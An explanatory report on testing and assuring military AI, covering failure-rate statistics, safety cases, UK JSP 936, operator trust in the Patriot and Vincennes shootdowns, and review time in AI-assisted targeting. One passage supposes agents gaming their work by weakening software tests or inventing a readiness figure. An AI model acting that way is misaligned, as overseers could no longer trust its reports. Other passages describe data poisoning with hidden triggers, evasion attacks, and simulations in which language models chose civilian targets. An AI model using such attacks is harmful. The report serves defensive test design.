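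British project teams must ensure that an AI system performs reliably within its operating envelope and must keep monitoring it there, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence key directives from JSP 936*. For the aid, the envelope might specify the aircraft types, maximum number of tracks, weather, amount of jamming and radar model. Testers would need to run trials throughout that range, especially near its edges, and should run some beyond it to learn how the aid fails. An aid that shows low confidence for an unfamiliar aircraft is much safer than one that labels it hostile with high confidence.

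The crew has to know when conditions are outside the envelope. This is easy when the limit is 200 tracks, since software can count them, but hard when an enemy drone flies at the speed and height of a light aircraft, because every number on the screen is then within its limits.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it, and risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate. The aid therefore needs stronger evidence once the operators stop making their own checks, just as it gets a stricter grade under MIL-STD-882E.

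The ministry may also require a replacement to perform at least as well as whatever did the job before. This rule is reasonable, since it would be odd to reject software that makes half as many mistakes as people, but it is difficult to apply to rare disasters. At the old crew's assumed rate of one airliner in 50,000, the battery would shoot one down every two and a half years, and few crews serve together long enough for anyone to measure such a rate. A practical test would be to show the same recordings to a crew with the aid and a crew without it, and count each crew's wrong identifications.

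Total harm can also increase even when the error rate per decision stays the same. If the force uses the aid to guard an area with five times the traffic, the same error rate means five times as many airliners destroyed. The team should therefore compare expected deaths per year as well as error rates.

### How much a clean record proves

Testers who see no failures cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% to find the largest *p* that is still plausible after *n* trials without a failure. When *p* is small, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%, because a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such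 a record.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.74/*n*, so the testers need more trials to support the same rate.

| Failure rate to support, with 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 474 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

Testing the battery's error rate of one airliner in 100,000, which assumed alert operators, would take 300,000 trials with a crew. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one crew working 2,000 hours a year. Testers would have to test the aid and the operators separately. A computer could replay 30,000 recorded airliners through the aid, and if none were labeled wrongly, the result would support a rate of one wrong label in 10,000. Exercises with planted wrong labels could test how often operators catch them. If those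 exercises supported a catch rate of at least 83%, as in the earlier example, the two tests together would support an error rate of roughly one airliner in 59,000.

That calculation is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Real errors may be harder to spot because the situations that confuse software, such as an off-course airliner in heavy rain whose identification equipment has failed, may also confuse people. Trainers should plant mistakes that the aid has made before.

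The trials must also be independent. If the aid updates its label 30 times during each of 100 flights, the testers have 3,000 labels but closer to 100 independent trials, which are too few to show an error rate below 3%.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad system will pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a supplier submits twenty unrelated versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Hiding the independent test data prevents developers from tuning a model to it, but testers should also limit how many times a supplier may try. When engineers repair a fault and run the test again, the count of trials restarts from zero.

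### Enemies, changed conditions and new versions

The 3/*n* rule holds only if future cases resemble the tests. Suppose the aid labels 3,000 airliners without an error, and 30 of them have faulty identification equipment. The result supports an error rate below 0.1% overall, but only below about 10% for those 30. If an enemy then jams the identification signal, every airliner will be like those 30, and the error rate could be as high as 10%, a hundred times the overall figure, even though the test report was accurate.

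*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) similarly warns that adversaries and unexpected conditions can undermine assurance based on testing alone. A routine change, such as a new flight route, can have the same effect. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) lists changes in missions, environments and data among the reasons for continual monitoring and revalidation. CSIS notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into use.

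Retraining deals with some of these changes but produces a model with no test record of its own. A version that has learned to recognise slow drones might have become worse at recognising light aircraft. According to CSIS, JSP 936 requires assurance to continue whenever somebody modifies a model. One check is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every track on which they disagree. A computer can do this overnight, whereas new trials with a crew might take weeks, so a hurried team will be tempted to skip the trials.

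Enemies can also attack a system through data poisoning, which means manipulating the data that developers use for training, validation or testing. A poisoned model may work normally until its input contains a feature that the attacker chose, so even a million clean trials won't reveal the attack if none contains that feature. Poisoned test data may be worse, since they can conceal a fault that the testers would otherwise find. The main defences are to record where every piece of data came from and to collect the independent test data separately.

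Evasion deceives a model during use without changing it, for example with a decoy or a copied identification signal. The US Department of Defense requires tests of how well a system survives attack to include both evasion and poisoning. It also requires testing against attempts to learn about a model by querying it, which could help an enemy prepare an evasion.

There is no general failure rate for such attacks, because the rate depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. A friendly team may fail to deceive the aid in three weeks, but an enemy may have three years and better information about the radar. The team's report should therefore state what it tried, how long it had and what it knew.

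### Language models on military tasks

Some of the best public evidence about language models comes from simulations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three general-purpose models direct an imaginary air conflict. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for fourteen turns and could choose three actions per country each turn. The list of thirty possible actions included diplomacy and attacks on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians, and attacks on them may or may not be lawful. Drinkall ran thirty simulations per model, ten in each of three regions.

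| Model | Simulations with an attack on a civilian target | Such attacks per simulation | Dual-use attacks per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama attacked civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini did, while the differences in dual-use attacks could be due to chance. The region made little difference to attacks on civilian targets. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average figure for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a shorter test would have missed some of the danger.

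The length of the simulations also matters because an action can be rare per choice but much more common per conflict. Six countries taking three actions in each of fourteen turns make up to 252 choices, which puts Gemini's rate of attacks on civilian targets at about 0.4% of choices. Yet one conflict in six included at least one such attack. If the attacks were spread evenly, a test of 100 separate choices would find none about 70% of the time.

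These numbers do not predict what a military planning tool would do. The list named hospitals and refugee camps as possible targets, no officer reviewed the choices, and all three models are now old. There were no human players, so the results cannot show whether a model is equivalent to a human staff. The samples are also too small to give precise rates. Gemini's five simulations in thirty are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 35%, and even none in thirty would have ruled out only rates above about 10%. The method is more useful than the scores, because a force could run it many more times on the model it plans to buy.

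### Agents that work over many steps

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review of 240 documented test practices, explains why that promise will be hard to keep.

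The review finds that those practices rely on eight assumptions, and that agents weaken each assumption. Testers assume that they can set bounds on a system's behaviour, specify its inputs and know what it will connect to. They expect a repeated test to give similar results, old evidence to remain valid and the system's objectives to stay the same. They also assume that results for separate parts will hold when the parts work together, and that a person can supervise the whole system.

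Test results may not hold for an agent with memory, because what it remembers from earlier work can change how it behaves. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step task without error only about 82% of the time. Testers therefore have to examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer.

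An agent can also cheat and produce a result that looks right. An agent told to repair software until it passes its tests might weaken the tests. One preparing a readiness report might make up a plausible figure for a unit that never replied. A tester who checked only the results would count both as clean trials in the 3/*n* calculation. If an agent cheated in 1% of 3,000 trials and did everything else correctly, the tester would report a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate was about 1%.

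Someone has to keep the tests where the agent can't change them and compare a sample of reports with the original records. Changing suppliers is also a reason to test again, because the new model may cheat more often even if its answers read just as well.

Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual users to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track AI use in policy documents, Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, citing a freedom of information request. Without a count of those uses, the ministry cannot calculate an error rate, even if staff report the mistakes they find.

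### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It has claims, evidence for each claim, and reasoning that connects the two. British teams must include the risks specific to AI in the safety case for the wider system, according to Burges Salmon. Part of one for the air-defence aid might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When the evidence expires |
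|---|---|---|
| The aid labels fewer than one airliner in 10,000 hostile | 30,000 recorded airliners, none mislabelled, from data hidden from the developers | The model, the radar or the flight routes change |
| Operators catch at least 83% of wrong labels | Labels planted in exercises, including at night | The crew shrinks or has less time per track |
| The aid withholds advice to engage when two tracks come close | Mathematical proof and simulator trials | Engineers change the tracking software |
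| The crew notices when the aid leaves its envelope | Exercises with jamming and unfamiliar aircraft | The enemy changes tactics |

The reasoning is easy to neglect because it is hard to put in a table. The team has to explain why recorded flights resemble those over this airfield, and why planted errors resemble real ones. For agents, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* identifies this reasoning as the weak point, because tests can meet the process requirements without supporting the claim. It finds that developers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a bounded mission or that software blocks certain actions at runtime. It also recommends setting conditions under which evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

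*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes something close to a safety case for American defence. Teams would collect evidence, from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity reports, under explicit claims and maintain it throughout the system's life. The framework is meant to make fielding faster as well as more rigorous, which is plausible if teams can reuse evidence for claims that an update does not affect.

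The usual objection to safety cases is that people write them to get a system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. An independent reviewer assigned to find flaws in the argument would make that mistake less likely, provided the reviewer could delay approval.

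### Difficulties in applying JSP 936

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements of JSP 936, a UK defence directive, and identifies eight areas of difficulty. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's summary of the paper, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. Their findings come from a close reading of the requirements, so they show where projects are likely to struggle but not how often.

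For the air-defence aid, a risk owner must decide whether 30,000 recorded flights are adequate evidence, and someone must notice when a new radar makes those recordings out of date. Trials of the crew need operators the battery may not be able to spare. CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, finds that British defence and security organisations lack the in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure to assure AI at scale. A risk owner without in-house help may have to ask the supplier to judge its own evidence.

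## Operators who trust machine advice too much or too little

The safety case for the air-defence aid depends on operators catching at least 83% of its wrong labels. Operators who trust the aid too much will catch fewer. Those who trust it too little may catch nearly all of them, but will also overrule correct labels. They could ignore a missile that the aid had labelled hostile, or advise the commander to fire at an airliner it had labelled civilian.

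### Errors of commission, errors of omission and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by confirming a "hostile" label on an airliner. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by not rechecking the track of an attack drone that the machine labelled civilian. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it.

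Errors of omission are harder to catch because there are far more places to look. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, the aid correctly labelled nine of the ten hostile aircraft, missed one, and wrongly labelled three other tracks hostile. The crew can find the three false alarms by rechecking the twelve labelled tracks, but has to recheck the other 9,988 to find the missed aircraft. Requiring operators to verify every "hostile" label therefore does nothing about omissions, and neither do exercises in which trainers plant only false "hostile" labels.

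One mistake does not prove that an operator is biased. If the aid is right 99 times in 100 and the operator has no other information, following it is sensible, even though the operator will be wrong one time in 100. To show bias, researchers need to know how accurate the advice was and what other evidence the operator had.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in all, so two of the 11 hit allied aircraft.

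The Patriot's maker says the weapon has automated operations with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A crew using it that way mainly has to notice when the machine is wrong and stop it. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. The cascade started with an error in an automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to automated settings made it worse.

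John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that such a weapon is "a de facto fully automated system" when its crew is poorly trained. By that account, these were errors of commission. But the Patriot crew had little information to check the machine's label against, because the battery lacked its communications equipment and the jet gave no identification signal. Much of the fault lay with whoever sent the battery into action without that equipment.

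*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with AEGIS, the Navy's combat system for air defence. According to CSET's summary, organisations can use the same technology differently, and their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. The summary adds that accidents can still happen even when efforts to reduce the bias succeed.

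### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's AEGIS combat system recorded the airliner climbing steadily after take-off, but several of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The airliner was at about 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship, but one operator remembered it being at 7,800 feet.

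The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the mistaking of the airliner for a fighter to an identification signal. An operator selected the airliner as it took off but left the equipment that reads such signals pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military signal, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, then seemed to come from the airliner, and the operator reported that it was an F-14 fighter. Investigators believed that this report convinced another crew member, who unconsciously distorted later data to fit it, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising the captain passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout in front of him. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.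 The investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's information alone.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes's 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do, stating that AEGIS correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected this output. That overstates what the system did. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that AEGIS "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied the correct altitude and a civilian signal, and the crew had to work out from these that the plane was an airliner. The investigation also doesn't describe anyone who read the correct altitude and decided to distrust it; the crew overrode the reading mainly because they believed one another.

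*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, offers another explanation for the reports that the aircraft was descending. The cruiser's captain asked about it by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. He was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. If this explanation is right, the software's renumbering helped to mislead the crew. According to the same history, the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian but did not pass this on, because he assumed that the cruiser's superior radar gave it a better picture. Too much trust in a machine therefore contributed to the disaster, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite it as a case of too little trust.

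### A test of 9,000 people in nine countries

Accidents show that trusting machine advice too much or too little can kill, but not how common either error is. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten more aircraft, with ten seconds for each at first and later seven.

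After most answers, respondents received advice and could change their minds. The survey attributed the advice to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which it described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of cases. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

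The curve shows how willing participants were to change their answers, but changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice from anyone who claimed to know more. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

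Confidence in their own skill also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7.

### West Point cadets and civilians

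In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
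|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The predicted rates in the last row are about twice the rates for automation bias because they leave out trials in which the advice was right. Nobody can follow wrong advice in those trials, so including them lowers the rate. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, then 20 errors in 258 trials is 7.8%. For the civilians, 143 errors in 796 trials is 18%. These figures differ slightly from the predicted rates because the statistical model also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The predicted rates are more useful to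 a battery commander because they estimate how often someone would accept a label when it is wrong.

The figures for aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, and they report 516. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce about 524 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed. That suggests the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as averse.

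This could change the result a good deal. If half of the 516 trials had right advice, the cadets kept their answer in 229 of those 258, or 89%. Suppose their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice. They would then have had nothing to change in about 199 of those trials, and would have rejected right advice in about 30 of the other 59, or roughly half. That is still a lot of good advice to ignore, but this estimate would change considerably if the cadets did better or worse than in practice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

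The finding on automation bias is firmer, because the difference between cadets and civilians persists after the adjustments, but military education may not have caused it. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, when more people had used AI, and had volunteered in return for a little course credit. They were also more sceptical of AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while many more civilians agreed than disagreed.

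### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used more experienced participants and a more realistic tool in *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that study participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The paper's abstract, reprinted on a security blog in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), adds that explanations led participants to evaluate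 the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

"Aversion" means something different here than in the West Point study. Kahn and colleagues counted rejections of correct advice, whereas the Israeli study compared approval of strikes recommended by a machine and by a human analyst. It does not show which strikes the participants should have approved, so reluctance to bomb a crowded building on a computer's recommendation may be good judgement. The absence of automation bias means that participants did not favour the machine over the analyst, but they could still have approved too many of the strikes that each recommended.

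Attitudes to the enemy mattered as well as attitudes to machines. One of the blog's readers wrote in a summary of the paper that vengeful participants, men and political conservatives approved more strikes. Vengefulness presumably changes over the course of a war, so approval rates from one month may be a poor guide to those in another.

### Experiments and reports from the field

These results seem to conflict with reports from Gaza, where operators allegedly took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. Even if the accounts are accurate, they do not refute the experiments, because operators can approve targets quickly for reasons other than trust in the system.

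Orders are the most obvious factor missing from the experiments, which let each person decide alone. A soldier works under rules about how certain an identification must be and how many checks to make. IEMed (2025) argues that a force's operating procedures ultimately determine the effect of its AI systems. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers, not operator bias. Even sceptical operators could confirm every label because headquarters had told them to.

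Operators may also become less sceptical of an aid as they use it repeatedly. Participants in the aircraft tests saw ten aircraft each, and the advice was wrong about half the time. But if 20,000 airliners pass the battery each year and the aid mislabels one in 10,000, its operators will see only two such errors a year. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators could therefore miss a larger share of a better aid's mistakes, even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

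Military Times' *The military’s fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Its operators had to press a key to continue, and they got used to doing so dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator kept restarting the machine and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. This is a single case in an opinion article, but many people click through software licences in the same habitual way.

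The effect of stress is less predictable. Cadets finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how people behave ten hours into a watch. Time pressure and hidden features made members of the public slightly more willing to change their answers, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that tools that reduce mental effort also encourage over-reliance. But on the Vincennes, people kept to their own false belief and neglected the machine's data, and medical advisers thought fatigue and stress had affected the crew.

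An artificial setting could distort the results in either direction. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Participants may have taken more care because researchers would see their answers, or less because nobody would die. The three experiments are good evidence against the claim that people, including soldiers, automatically defer to machines, but weak evidence about how a crew would behave in its sixth month of using an aid that is nearly always right.

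None of the experiments measured errors of omission. In the aircraft tests, participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers, so the tests could not show what they would have missed by waiting for a prompt. It remains unknown how often operators overlook an attacker that the aid has not flagged.

### When the operator and the tool disagree

Suppose there are only two possible labels, "friendly" and "enemy", and that the operator first thinks one is right while the tool recommends the other. One of them must be correct. Let *q* be the chance that the tool is right in such a disagreement, *b* the rate at which the operator follows wrong advice, and *r* the rate at which the operator rejects right advice. The chance that the final answer is wrong is then:

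final error = (1 − *q*)*b* + *qr*

The first part covers cases in which the operator gives in to wrong advice from the tool, and the second covers cases in which the operator refuses to accept correct advice. The table compares some operators. All values of *b* and *r* are illustrative, not measurements from the experiments.

| Operator | *b* | *r* | Error if *q* = 0.9 | Error if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
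| Stubborn | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| More trusting | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Better at telling good advice from bad | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Always follows the tool | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Never follows the tool | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The stubborn operator follows wrong advice only one time in ten, which would look excellent in a test of automation bias alone. But when the tool is right in 90% of disagreements, this operator is wrong in 73% of them. With the same habits, the operator is wrong in only 17% of disagreements when the tool is right in 10%. So nobody can tell whether an operator trusts a tool too much without knowing how often the tool is right when they disagree.

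That figure can be very different from the tool's overall accuracy. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of aircraft and the operator about 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the tool is right in 190 and only the operator is right in 40, so *q* is 83%. If the operator can also call each pilot by radio, and this raises the operator's accuracy to 99%, only the tool is right in about 10 cases and only the operator in about 50. *q* then falls to 16%, and the operator should usually overrule the same tool when they disagree.

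A check by a stubborn operator can be worse than no check. At *q* = 0.9, always following the tool gives an error rate of 10%. An operator who follows 10% of the tool's wrong advice does better than that only if they reject less than 10% of its right advice. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, but a force might accept many needless delays to avoid destroying one airliner. The formula also leaves out omissions, because an operator who never examines a track has no opinion that could differ from the tool's.

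### Training

The usual remedy for misplaced trust is training, and the cadets' results are encouraging. But a short course could do harm if it took people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little were the most ready to switch their answers. This is a reason to test courses before relying on them, but not proof that they do harm, since the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

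Training aimed only at automation bias could also make people reject good advice. The training provision of a 2023 international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, mentions automation bias but not aversion to machine advice. Suppose a course that dwelt on serious computer errors halved the stubborn operator's *b* to 0.05 but raised *r* to 0.9. At *q* = 0.9, the final error would rise from 73% to about 82%. Trainers should therefore mix right and wrong advice in exercises, measure both rates and tell operators afterwards which labels were wrong. The exercises should also include attackers that the aid has failed to flag.

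### Confidence displays and explanations

A display showing how confident the software is in each label could help operators decide when to follow its advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The cadets' response was sensible given what they were told, and they would respond the same way if a supplier exaggerated its tests.

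The certainty figures on the display must therefore be accurate. Of 1,000 labels that the aid marks as 90% certain, about 900 should be right, and testers can check this against recorded flights. They would need to repeat the check for unusual aircraft and jammed signals, because software can assign high certainty to wrong labels when its inputs are unfamiliar. Even an accurate figure describes the aid's labels in general and does not account for what a pilot has just told the operator by radio.

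Explanations have better support from the Israeli experiments, but closing the gap between approvals of human and machine advice is an improvement only if the machine's advice is good enough to justify the extra approvals. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests in healthcare in which experts often struggled to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them. One of Schneier's readers argued that an analyst who can see some of the inputs cannot tell whether the software has left others out.

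Showing operators the underlying evidence may work better than explaining a machine's conclusion. The large screens on the Vincennes could not display an aircraft's changing altitude, so officers had to look down at a separate readout. Crowe recommended adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the main display. That would have shown the captain the disputed fact without requiring anyone to trust an algorithm's conclusion.

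### Forced independent judgement

A third remedy is to make operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice. Every participant in the aircraft tests did this, and was reminded of that first answer when given the chance to change it. This may partly explain why so few cadets followed wrong advice, but it may also have made people defend their first answer against good advice. Neither test included a group that saw the advice first, so the size of either effect is unknown. The cadets' low error rate cannot be assumed to apply to a battery whose screen shows the label from the start.

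Independent judgement also requires independent evidence. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not establish that they had reached that view separately. When four people repeat the same mistake, their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. A useful rule for the air-defence aid would be to consult a source that neither the operator nor the aid has used, such as the pilot or air traffic control, whenever the two disagree. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs encourage this kind of independent check.

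The drawback is that radio calls take time. If each lasts twenty seconds, two operators can make at most six a minute, far fewer than the tracks the aid can label. They would have to choose which aircraft to radio, and the aid's labels are a poor guide because any attacker it has missed will be among the aircraft it labels friendly or civilian.

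## What happens to human checking when output speeds up

When software produces more recommendations and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers check a smaller share of them, whether they are careful or trusting. For example, if two operators can make six radio calls a minute to check tracks and the air-defence aid starts labelling twice as many, they will check half as large a share. This matters most in the selection of targets for air strikes, which US and Israeli forces have made much faster.

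### The arithmetic of review

The average time available for each check is reviewers' total time divided by the number of recommendations. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 167 reviewer-hours, which is 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommended targets (2%) are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors would stop 16 and miss four. With less time, they would presumably catch fewer. The table assumes that ten minutes of review finds 80% of the errors, and that each minute finds the same share of the errors still left.

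| Review per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Errors caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 5% | 19 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 15% | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 55% | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 80% | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 96% | 1 |

These error rates are illustrative. Real reviewers probably notice the obvious mistakes first, which would make short checks better than they look here.

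A headquarters could let targets wait instead of shortening the checks. Seven reviewers on duty at all times can check about 1,000 targets a day at ten minutes each. If the software proposes 1,200 a day, the queue grows by about 200 each day, and after five days a new target waits almost a day for its check. By then a missile launcher may have driven away, or a family may have come home. The other options are to find more reviewers or slow the software down, and neither is attractive during a war.

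Faster AI output could require many more people to check it. Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* reports that the Army told GAO it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day and could reach 5,000 a day with more advanced tools. If each target takes ten minutes to check, one person would need a little over nine hours to check 55. Checking 5,000 a day would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts.

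### Maven in the Iran campaign

Maven flagged targets, identified the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposed the route and munitions, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, a third of the first day's rate. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

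That speed sometimes protected people. Brennan cites a general who credits AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. Spending ten minutes reviewing a missile warning would be a mistake, because the crew could receive it too late to act.

The staffing figures are more worrying. Identifying targets took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and AI apparently helped reduce that to about 20 people in the Iran campaign, according to Tech Brew. If 2,000 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves over an eight-hour shift, they could spend 16 hours of staff time on each target. Twenty people would have less than ten minutes per target. The comparison is rough, because the earlier analysts had to find the targets as well as check them, and software now does much of the finding. But people who spend hours assembling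 the evidence for a target have more time to notice that something is wrong with it.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, according to former US official Steven Feldstein, reviewers had very little time to make sure that targets were legitimate. The public evidence does not establish how little. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that fixed sites usually come from a list compiled by US Central Command over decades and examined by military lawyers. Reviewers then check each site again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 people had worked twelve hours a day for two days on the first 1,000 targets, they could have spent about 29 minutes on each. The figure of 86 seconds is therefore a rate of attack and does not measure how long each check took.

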